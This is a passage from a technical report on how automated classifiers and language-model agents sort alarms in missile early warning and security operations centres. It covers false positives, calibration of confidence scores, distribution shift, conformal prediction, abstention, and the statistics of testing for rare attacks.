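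Software that combines the data into one score also hides how much each source contributed. If the satellite, the radar and an intelligence report about a hostile country's intentions all feed a score of 0.97, a commander cannot tell from the number whether both sensors indicated a launch or one gave a very strong signal. If she has also read the intelligence report, she may count it twice, once in the score and once in her own judgment. Showing where the data came from, as the DIU demands, would help if someone has time to check. A simpler precaution is to keep the infrared and radar assessments separate until the crew has seen both.

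Satellites and radar will not always both detect a missile. Existing warning satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track some hypersonic weapons, according to the auditors' report described by The Cipher Brief, and a weapon that flies low stays below a radar's horizon for longer. The Pentagon plans at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit to help detect and track such weapons. These infrared satellites will provide more views of each missile, but they will not add a second kind of sensor, and they will produce false tracks of their own.

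### Russia and China

Very little is public about how other nuclear powers sort their alarms. Russia has its own warning satellites and radars. Saltini and colleagues describe both the American and Russian command systems as vast and decades old, with hundreds of linked parts serving a single decision-maker. This suggests that both would be hard to modernise, but it doesn't show whether Russian crews use machine learning, at what threshold, or with what results. The error rates of Russia's current system are unknown to outsiders, and they can't be inferred from the Soviet false alarm of 1983 because the software has been written since.

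The US Defense Department has assessed that China operates infrared satellites and several large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reports this assessment in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study of Chinese expert writing. Saltini and colleagues argue that China's command system makes it easier to install new technology quickly because it is simpler and has no Cold War hardware.

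The Jamestown Foundation considers automated Chinese retaliation unlikely. It is more concerned about the warning data, because Chinese experts are interested in fusing data from different kinds of sensors and are optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. It argues that this could undermine dual phenomenology, for much the same reason that a single fused score could in the United States. But the experts' writing doesn't show what the Chinese military has installed. Its system might well keep radar and satellite assessments separate, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

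## How intrusion-detection systems sort alerts

Software that sorts intrusion alerts is easier to test in public than software that sorts missile tracks, because anyone with a recorded attack can replay it through a test network and see which alerts the software sorts correctly.

### One alert, from log entry to verdict

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses an alert from one such test network to show how automated triage can go wrong. A user's mail program logged in to a mail server, which recorded the login in its log. A security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from across an organisation and checks them against rules, then raised an alert with a severity of 3 out of 15. The rule that triggered the alert matches every successful login to that type of server. The same user logged in seven times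 in three minutes, always from the same internal address.

Many systems next group related alerts into an incident. Microsoft's Defender product links alerts that share a piece of evidence, such as a file or an internet address, so an analyst using it would probably see the seven logins as one incident. Grouping shortens the queue, but a mistaken link can hide a serious alert among harmless ones. The software then gives the incident a priority score, typically based on the rule's severity, the machines' importance and any outside intelligence about the addresses. Seven successful logins from inside the network would rank near the bottom of the queue.

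When a junior analyst reaches the incident, she looks for evidence the rule ignored. In this case there were no failed logins and no logins from outside, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting would explain the pattern, so she closes the alert. If she had found signs of an attack, she would have escalated it to a senior colleague. Her verdict goes into the record, and some centres also use it to train the next version of a classifier. A closed alert may never be reviewed again, so closing one for a real attack is the worst mistake she can make at this stage.

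Software can do parts of this work in four main ways, and one centre may use them all.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature detection | Network traffic or log entries, and a written rule | A match or no match | Misses attacks that no rule describes, and flags harmless events that look like attacks |
| Anomaly detection | A profile of past activity | A score for how unusual new activity is | Flags harmless activity that happens to be new |
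| Supervised ranking | Features of past alerts, with analysts' verdicts | A predicted verdict or a place in the queue | Repeats analysts' mistakes, and does badly on rare kinds of incident |
| Language-model agent | The alert, and whatever records the model looks up | A verdict with written reasons | Closes a real attack after its searches find nothing |

### Rules that match too much

A signature takes little computing power to run, and an analyst who can read the rule can see why it matched. But it matches events regardless of why they happened. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an interviewee describes a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command for deleting data from a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The team couldn't turn the signature off, presumably because a real attacker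 might use the same words.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion-detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. Nearly half received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some at large companies received more than 100,000 with fewer than 20 analysts to handle them. The 99% false-positive rate in the paper's title is one lead analyst's remark about his or her own centre, not a measurement. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in every 200.

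The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" both for false alarms, in which there was no security event, and for benign triggers, in which the rule matched legitimate activity. Better rules can reduce false alarms, but recognising a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organisation, which may not appear in the traffic. One team investigated a surge in ICMP messages, which computers use to test connections, before learning that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them.

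Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of what analysts call false positives are benign triggers. They recruited a small sample through personal contacts, but the later count by Yang and colleagues at the Illinois centre is consistent with this conclusion. No classifier can be expected to sort these alerts correctly from network traffic alone.

### Why unusual traffic is usually harmless

Anomaly detectors build a profile of past activity, such as how much data each machine sends and where, and score new activity by how far it departs from that profile. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few of these detectors were in everyday use when machine learning was already successful at filtering spam and recommending products.

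Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually learns only from normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. This would work if the examples covered nearly everything harmless, but network traffic is too varied for that. Even within one network, the mix of applications and the length of connections can vary widely over short periods. A late backup or a misconfigured printer may produce traffic that the detector has never seen. Because attacks are rare, these harmless oddities will usually outnumber them, and Axelsson's calculation shows how few of the resulting alarms would be real.

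Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap", in which a detector reports that something is abnormal but the operator must still work out whether it is an attack. The answer depends partly on local policy. Heavy file sharing might be routine in a university hall of residence but a serious breach of the rules at a bank. A profile of "normal" learned on one network is therefore a poor guide to another, and good results on a small laboratory network are weak evidence about a large one. They recommended aiming a detector at a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and finding out why the detector works before trusting it.

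Machine learning has improved enormously since 2010, and modern models can probably build much better profiles, but a better profile doesn't show why somebody did something unusual. The detector would also have to relearn the profile whenever the network changed, and if an intruder was already present during the learning period, it would learn the intruder's activity as normal.

### Microsoft's guided response

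Supervised classifiers learn from past alerts that analysts have labelled with their verdicts. One of the best-documented examples is the guided-response system that Microsoft launched in April 2024, described in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024). The system describes each alert by 67 numerical features and five categorical ones, including the detector that raised it and the organisation it came from. It combines the features of all the alerts in an incident, compresses them to about 40 numbers, and passes these to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on how to classify the incident. The possible classes are true positive, false positive and "benign positive", Microsoft's term for an incident that is merely informative.

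The model's precision was 87% and its recall 86%, averaged over the three grades and 12 regions. Microsoft shows customers only the recommendations that pass a threshold meant to keep them right 90% of the time, and these cover 41% of incidents.

In Freitas and Gharib's test, analysts had graded 1,149 incidents as true positives, and the model labelled 19% of them wrongly, 170 as benign and 50 as false. Freitas and Gharib call such errors rare and put them at 2.4%, but that is a share of all the test incidents in one region, most of which were not attacks. The 19% figure is more useful for judging how often a real attack would get the wrong label, although the confidence threshold may screen out some of these errors.

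To save memory, the developers also kept at most 1,000 incidents for each combination of detectors and grade, so the most common kinds of incident were underrepresented in the tests. About a fifth of the test incidents were true positives, so precision would probably be lower in a centre where real attacks are much rarer.

### Language models as junior analysts

A language-model agent works more like the analyst who checked the mail logins. A developer connects a large language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, to the centre's search tools and gives it an alert. The model chooses what to look up and, after each result, either searches again or writes a verdict with its reasons. Some designs divide the job. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one in which separate agents choose the investigative steps, gather the evidence and reach the decision. Unlike a supervised classifier, an agent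 can start work without labelled alerts from the organisation.

Tsegai and colleagues ran one of the most thorough public tests. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts. The recording came with notes on which events belonged to an attack, and by those notes 225 of the alerts came from the attack and 1,022 did not. They then tried five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The best of the five missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70%.

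The agents' search records suggest why. ReAct, a design that uses the result of each search to choose the next, dismissed 30% of attack alerts when at least one search returned a record and 99% when none did. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine, but the agents tended to treat it as evidence that nothing had happened. This habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless, so dismissing them is usually correct. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks.

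Asking an agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. On review, one design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 right ones wrong.

The researchers then built their own system, AIDA. One agent gathers evidence and gives a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than the five designs did, and it doesn't treat a search that finds nothing as proof that an alert is harmless. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The first agent called the mail logins an attack with a stated confidence of 0.95, but the third overruled it. Calibration measures how closely stated confidences like this one match how often the verdicts are correct.

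Most of the improvement in catching attacks seems to come from how the first agent gathers and weighs evidence, rather than from the debate between agents. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The extra agents mainly reduced false alarms.

The test was also easier than it looks. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. Such a filter isn't a fair competitor, because nobody could have chosen those rules without the labels, but its score means that the main result mostly measures whether an agent recognises two kinds of web-server probing. AIDA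 missed one of the two alerts in which the intruder gained greater control of a machine, which were probably the most serious in the sample. On a second recording with more varied attacks, it did well, missing one of 20 attack alerts, though 20 is a small sample.

AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At the Illinois centre's alert volume and base rate, the same error rates would produce 280 to 1,570 false escalations a day, and only about one in 120 escalated alerts would be real. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, so processing every alert there would cost $2,600 to $14,600 a day. That may be a reasonable price for removing almost 99% of the queue, but nine analysts would still have a great many alerts to check.

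A filter that removes false alarms can also remove real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model as the last step, after other software had combined and scored the alerts. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the underlying events, along with details such as the user's role and usual working hours. It cut false positives from 33 a day to about three. But in 59 alerts, the events given to the model included part of an attack that the researchers were scoring, and the model closed between 21 and 31 of those alerts. Between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected no longer reached an analyst. The share of all attacks that reached an analyst fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

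Newer models have scored much better, though on easier material. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on two sets of alerts from public datasets, 135 alerts in total. GPT-5 labelled 98% of the first set and 97% of the second correctly, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 96% and 89%. The datasets supplied the true labels, and half of the alerts in the larger set were real attacks. At the Illinois base rate, if a model were 98% accurate on both attacks and harmless alerts, only about one in 200 of the alerts it flagged would be real attacks. The researchers wanted to know whether models could match a junior analyst, but scores on public test data do not directly compare the two.

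The choice of model alone can greatly affect how well a system sorts alerts. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five freely downloadable models. One of the smallest, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1, but another of similar size caught only 9% of the attack alerts. Results for GPT-4.1 are already a poor guide to the best current models, and a centre that changes its model should repeat its tests.

### How much time the models save

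Evidence on time saved is much weaker than evidence on accuracy. Tsegai and colleagues measured how long AIDA takes but did not compare it with analysts, and they left its effect on analysts' workload to future research. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a language-model agent cut triage time from 7.5 to 6.0 minutes and caught an attack that fixed rules had missed. The test used six artificial alerts and simulated times, however, so it shows little about how the agent would perform in a working centre. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists a 2023 system that cut investigation time by 37% but notes that its evaluation was also small.

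Observations of real centres suggest more modest uses. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to language models over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. They mostly asked for help interpreting technical data and writing, and made the decisions themselves. The paper also describes a study in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a model alone often omitted critical details or contained errors, but those that analysts and models wrote together could reduce the analysts' effort. Models may therefore save time on reports well before anyone can trust them to close alerts.

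### When verdicts become training data

A supervised classifier needs labels, and analysts' verdicts are the easiest to obtain. In *Automated False Positive Filtering for esNetwork Alerts* (2022), the developer had no labelled alerts and created labels from comments that analysts had left on their filter rules. *REFINE* (2026), a triage system, learns from analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss alerts, and its developers also use those decisions to test it. They acknowledge that two analysts may reasonably label the same alert differently. A high score in such a test shows that the system agrees with the analysts, who may be wrong.

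Analysts' error rates are hard to find out, but one recent study measured them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees' decisions were correct in 83% of cases, although they could rarely justify them correctly. If verdicts like these became the labels, a perfect classifier would score 83% on a test, while one that copied every mistake would score 100%. Twelve people in one centre are too few to establish the error rate elsewhere, but even a much lower rate would matter for a classifier meant to find one attack in thousands of alerts.

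Analysts' mistakes are unlikely to be random. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts who monitor other companies' networks feel pressure to report anything suspicious, because missing an attack would make them look incompetent or could lead to fines. Some other centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which gives them a reason to dismiss alerts quickly. A classifier trained on their decisions can learn both habits. Microsoft's model includes the organisation's identity among its inputs so that it can adapt to each customer's preferences. This helps if a customer has good reasons for dismissing a certain kind of alert, but if the customer is wrong, the model may learn to recommend the same mistake.

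Alerts that nobody reviews can weaken the next classifier and make the current filter look better than it is. Suppose that 100 alerts in a month belong to real attacks. The filter closes 40 of them without review, and analysts correctly identify 50 of the other 60 and dismiss 10. If the software stores every closed alert as harmless, the next training set will contain 50 attack alerts with the right label and 50 with the wrong one. If it leaves out the unreviewed alerts, the new classifier will learn nothing from the 40 that the old one missed. The filter will also appear to have missed none, because all 50 attack alerts that the team knows about reached the analysts, when it actually missed 40%.

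Microsoft trains its system only on incidents that an analyst has graded. The company's public GUIDE dataset contains about 1 million graded incidents from 6,100 organisations in one region over two weeks. Freitas and Gharib report that the region produced 4.7 million incidents in two weeks, so if the two counts are comparable, analysts graded only about a fifth. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that this selective grading introduces some bias. Customers probably grade the incidents they find interesting or easy, but the model also has to make recommendations about the rest.

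Written rules can accumulate mistakes in a similar way. Analysts often respond to a false positive by adding an exception to the rule that caused it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how these exceptions build up and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception that was harmless when an analyst wrote it may later hide an attacker who uses the same program or address.

After a team discovers a breach, it can correct some labels by reviewing the alerts it closed at the time. To find mistakes sooner, analysts could also check a random sample of closed alerts, but this is slow when attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 is real and the filter wrongly closes a tenth of the real ones, about one closed alert in 100,000 is a missed attack. Analysts who checked 100 closed alerts a day would find one roughly every three years. They would do better to check more of the alerts whose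 classification was least certain, or to plant simulated attacks and count how many the filter closes. Simulated attacks give quick results, but only for the kinds of attack the team thought to simulate.

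## What a classifier's confidence score means

In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, an agent labeled seven routine mail logins an attack with a confidence of 0.95. Whether that score means a 95% chance of an attack, as most readers would assume, depends on how the software produced it and whether anyone has compared such scores with what actually happened. Nobody can make that comparison for the label "nuclear attack".

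### From raw outputs to a score

A neural network is a classifier built from many layers of simple arithmetic. Its last layer produces one number for each possible label. This number is called a logit and can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

**score for a label = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all the labels**

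where e is about 2.718. Suppose a network gives a track logits of 5 for "missile launch", 2 for "false track" and 1 for "fire". The exponentials are about 148, 7.4 and 2.7, so the score for "missile launch" is 148 divided by 158.5, or 0.94.

The softmax formula does not use any measure of how often the label is right, even though the scores look like probabilities. Doubling every logit would leave the labels in the same order but raise the top score to 0.997. The scores also add up to 1 across the available labels even when none of them is correct. A satellite falling back to Earth is none of the three, so a high score for it would mean only that one label fitted better than the other two.

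Training pushes scores towards probabilities. Developers usually train a network to minimise a penalty that grows as the score for the correct label shrinks. If the network were flexible enough and had unlimited data of the kind it will meet in use, the scores that minimise this penalty would be the true probabilities. Real training data are limited, however. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that once a large network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can keep reducing the penalty by raising its scores for those correct labels. In one training run, this stage cut the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the scores less accurate as probabilities.

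### When 0.95 means 0.60

A classifier is calibrated if, for every score p, a share p of the cases given that score are labeled correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 alerts "attack" with a score of 0.95, and 600 of them are real attacks. If it were calibrated, about 950 would be real attacks. The gap of 0.35 is even more serious in odds. A score of 0.95 implies odds of 19 to 1, but the actual odds are 1.5 to 1, so the score overstates the odds almost thirteen times. If acting wrongly is ten times worse than failing to act, the expected-cost rule sets the threshold for acting at 91%. All 1,000 alerts score above that threshold, but none should pass it because the actual probability of an attack is only 60%.

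Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises such gaps in one number. The tester sorts predictions into bins by score, often 15 of them, and finds the gap between the average score and the share correct in each. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

**ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin × gap in the bin)**

If those 1,000 alerts were the whole test, ECE would be 35%. If they were part of a test of 100,000 alerts, and the other 99,000 had perfectly calibrated scores, ECE would be only 0.35%, even though the "attack" labels would be just as unreliable. Detectors of rare attacks are nearly always in this position. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which would still be 35% here. A buyer should ask for separate calibration figures for the "attack" label.

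Calibration is also different from accuracy. At the Illinois computing centre, a program that gave every alert the base rate of 0.0001 as its probability of being real would be perfectly calibrated but useless for triage. A classifier that was right every time would still be badly calibrated if it always gave a score of 0.6. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, reflects both calibration and accuracy. But when attacks are rare, missing them barely changes the score. A program that put the chance of an attack at zero for every Illinois alert would have a Brier score of 0.0001, where zero is perfect.

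A score also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 tracks of a common kind, 6,000 of them launches, and five tracks of a rare kind, three of them launches. A score of 0.60 is reasonable for both, but the 95% confidence interval for the true share of launches runs from 59% to 61% for the common kind and from 15% to 95% for the rare one. Statisticians call uncertainty that more data would remove "epistemic", and the rest "aleatoric". A commander who sees only 0.60 can't tell which kind of uncertainty she faces, or whether waiting for more data is likely to help.

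### High scores on unfamiliar inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence scores of a very common type of network rise if the input is extreme enough. Ideally, a network's scores would fall when the input is unlike its training data.

These networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input. The outermost regions extend for ever. As an input moves outwards through one of them, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others keeps widening. With two labels, a gap of 10 gives a top score of 0.99995. In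 almost every direction the top score approaches 1, whether or not the input contains any evidence for the label.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, but their experiments found a milder version of the problem there too. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle had an average top score of 0.95 on new pictures of them, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed random noise. A missile classifier that works from calculated speed and acceleration may be more exposed to this problem than an image classifier, because a faulty calculation can produce values that no real object could reach. Northrop Grumman has not published the design of its false-track filter, so outsiders can't tell whether the proof applies to it.

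Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low scores to noise. This cut the average score on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26 without reducing accuracy. For photographs of other everyday objects, the average fell only from 0.76 to 0.74 on one set and stayed at 0.76 on another. Such training seems to work better on inputs very unlike the training data than on slightly unfamiliar ones. That would limit its use in early warning, where the false tracks that matter most are the ones that look like missiles.

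### What distribution shift does to calibration

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of how it affects the confidence scores that different methods produce. They distorted test images in 16 ways at five strengths, and ran further tests on text, advertising and genetic data. Accuracy and calibration both deteriorated with every method as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary data did not usually carry over to shifted data. In the genetic test, they mixed DNA from the ten classes of bacteria used in training with DNA from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with scores of 0.9 or more were right.

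Some newer networks do better. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image models were underconfident on familiar pictures, with scores below their actual accuracy. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so a moderate amount brought these models closer to calibration. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Classifiers adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

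Warning satellites may not get the same benefit. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant public test in *Beyond Accuracy*, although it concerns scenes on the ground, not missiles. They attached simple classifiers to 16 image models and tested them on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Confidence fell much less, and expected calibration error (ECE) under the heaviest cloud ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

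Eight of the models had been pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery. On clean images they were about as well calibrated as the general-purpose models, but they became more overconfident under every kind of shift. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that these models' internal representations changed less as image quality fell, so their confidence scores also changed less. The 16 models' calibration ranking on clean images also had almost no relation to their ranking under moderate cloud.

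These results show that a buyer who picked the best-calibrated model on clear-weather data could easily have picked one of the worst for bad weather. They do not flatly contradict the 2025 results, because Roschewitz and colleagues retrained their pretrained models for each task, while Lehmann and colleagues left theirs unchanged, and the heaviest simulated cloud covers the whole image.

### Confidence in words

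A language-model agent usually states its confidence in the text it generates. The 0.95 for the mail logins was produced this way and was not a softmax score over the labels "attack" and "harmless". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right.

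*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading language models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and recorded the confidence each model gave for each answer. Some questions were unknowable, so the right response was to report a guess. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser, despite answering a reasonable share of the questions correctly. The questions covered skills such as spatial reasoning and precise arithmetic, so the results may not carry over to security alerts.

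According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), language models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is correct, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the internal activity so that stated confidence followed the signal reduced calibration error considerably. A security team could try this on a model it runs itself, but generally not on one it rents over the internet, because it has access only to the model's text output.

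### Four repairs and what they assume

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. The developer divides every logit by the same number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. The developer chooses the temperature that makes the scores best fit labelled cases kept out of training. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 would lower the score for "missile launch" from 0.94 to 0.74 without changing the label. In a test by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer image network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

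The method relies on the cases used to set the temperature being similar to those the network later classifies. When Ovadia and colleagues distorted one set of images, a quarter of the tests had an ECE of at least 0.29 before scaling and still had at least 0.18 after it. On shifted advertising data, scaling made calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues found that scaling also raised the ECE of one of the newer models, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two heaviest levels of distortion. That makes sense for an underconfident model, because scaling raises its scores to match its accuracy on familiar data, and they are then too high when accuracy drops.

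Ensembles, which average the scores of several networks trained from different random starting points, are more robust. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the average. The corresponding figure for ensembles on the same distorted images was 0.11, and Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit from only five networks. Roschewitz and colleagues also found ensembles among the best methods, particularly when they adapted the members from large pretrained models and applied temperature scaling to each before averaging.

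An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Lehmann and colleagues averaged five classifiers built on one shared image model, but this did not prevent the deterioration under cloud. If the shared model has lost the relevant information, all five classifiers will probably go wrong together. Five missile classifiers trained on the same archive would likewise share any mistakes in its labels. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration under shift tended to worsen it on familiar data, so a warning centre may have to choose between better calibration on ordinary days and better calibration in a crisis.

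Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a method that starts by scoring how well each labelled case fits with the others. In the usual version, the developer takes perhaps 1,000 cases kept out of training, measures how poorly the correct label fits each one, and sets a cutoff that about 99% of them meet. For a new track, the software lists every label that meets the cutoff. A clear track might get only "missile launch", and a doubtful one both "missile launch" and "false track". If the new track comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 cases, the set will contain the correct label at least 99% of the time, even if the network is poor.

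That guarantee covers all events together, so it can hold even if the software misses every attack. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, the software could leave "attack" out of the set every time there was one and still be right 99.99% of the time. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee can fail when only the mix of labels changes, as it would if attacks became more likely. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes a related failure, in which the sets miss the correct label too often because hard cases have become more common. Developers can compensate by making the sets larger, which recovered some of the lost coverage in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026). But a warning crew learns nothing from a set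 that lists every label, even though it always includes the correct one.

The last remedy is abstention, in which the classifier passes ambiguous cases to experts instead of labeling them. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes the aim as better performance on the remaining cases. Classifiers usually abstain when the score is below a threshold, but this fails when wrong answers have high scores. The models tested by Lehmann and colleagues almost never abstained under the heaviest cloud, although they were right only 15% of the time.

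The same thing can happen in intrusion detection. *VX-One* (2026) presents a triage system for network attacks and tests it on families of attacks withheld from training, one at a time. In some of these tests, the system almost never abstained and mostly classified the unfamiliar attacks as harmless traffic. The paper also found no threshold that worked across different datasets. These results are fairly credible because developers have little reason to exaggerate the failures of their own system.

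*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee accuracy under every possible shift unless it makes assumptions about the shift or can abstain. One approach uses unlabelled examples of the new data to learn when to abstain, but someone must first collect those examples. The method in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) also needs new data, because it detects a shift by comparing the distribution of recent scores with that of older ones. A busy network can supply enough alerts for this in minutes, but a warning crew that sees about 217 tracks a day would need eleven hours to collect a hundred.

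### Testing without attacks

There are no real examples of a nuclear attack on North America with which to calibrate a classifier's score. The number of examples a tester would need depends on how low an error rate they want to demonstrate. If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls below 5% when p is above about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n tests without an error is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 representative cases if the classifier makes no errors, or about 47,000 if it makes one.

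This is achievable for false alarms, at least in peacetime, because every ordinary event tests whether the classifier wrongly calls it a nuclear attack. At the Space Force's count of 6,500 potential missile events a month, collecting 30,000 would take less than five months. But an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still be too high, because it would produce a false attack label about every month and a half. By the same 3/n rule, showing that false labels occur less than once a decade would take about thirty years without one, and every software update could restart the count.

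Bounding the rate of missed attacks at even 1 in 100 requires data from about 300 attacks. Other countries' missile launches are only a partial substitute, because none of them is a nuclear attack. They also provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because 200 missiles fired from the same country on one night, in the same weather, are closer to a single test than to 200.

Engineers understand trajectories, rocket plumes and radar well enough to simulate thousands of attacks, including combinations of weather, launch sites and sensor failures that have never occurred. When a classifier fails in a simulation, its developers find a weakness they can fix. Success is harder to interpret because all the runs share the simulator's assumptions. After 30,000 runs without an error, the bound of 1 in 10,000 on the error rate applies only to simulated attacks. If there is a 1% chance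 that the simulator leaves out something that would make the classifier miss a real attack, the overall chance of a miss could be about 1%, and another million runs would not reduce it. Simulators are likely to be least accurate about what an enemy would choose to do, including any attempt at deception.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo on nuclear command systems, recommends testing AI on data relevant to its deployment, under a wide range of realistic conditions, and with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. This is good advice, but the memo doesn't set acceptable error rates or say how many test cases would be enough. Even if developers follow the advice carefully, a score of 0.9999 for "nuclear attack" is at best a conclusion drawn from simulated attacks and an assumed base rate, not a measured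 frequency.

### How long certainty takes

A warning crew can often get a more reliable answer by waiting for more data. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how long to wait. In his sequential test, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each new observation's likelihood ratio and adds it to a running total. The tester declares an attack if the total reaches an upper threshold, rules one out if it falls to a lower threshold, and otherwise keeps observing. The thresholds are approximately:

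**upper threshold = ln((1 − miss rate) ÷ false-alarm rate)**

**lower threshold = ln(miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate))**

For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a miss rate of 1 in 100, the upper threshold is ln 9,900, or about 9.2, and the lower one is about −4.6. Suppose that during a real attack the evidence adds 0.5 to the total each second. The total would reach 9.2 after about 18 seconds. After five seconds it would be 2.5, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 12.

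The error rates and the rate of 0.5 per second are illustrative, since no government has published real figures. But the table shows how much worse the results could be with a short cutoff. The last two columns give the probability of an attack for two assumed starting odds.

| Seconds of evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack, starting from odds of 1 to 1,000 | Probability of attack, starting from odds of 1 to 1,000,000 |
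|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 18.4 | 9,900 | 91% | 1% |
| 30 | 3.3 million | 99.97% | 77% |
| 37 | 108 million | more than 99.99% | 99% |

Wald's thresholds control how often the test misses an attack and how often it declares one when there is none. A declared attack can still be improbable. At starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000, a declaration of attack would be wrong 99% of the time.

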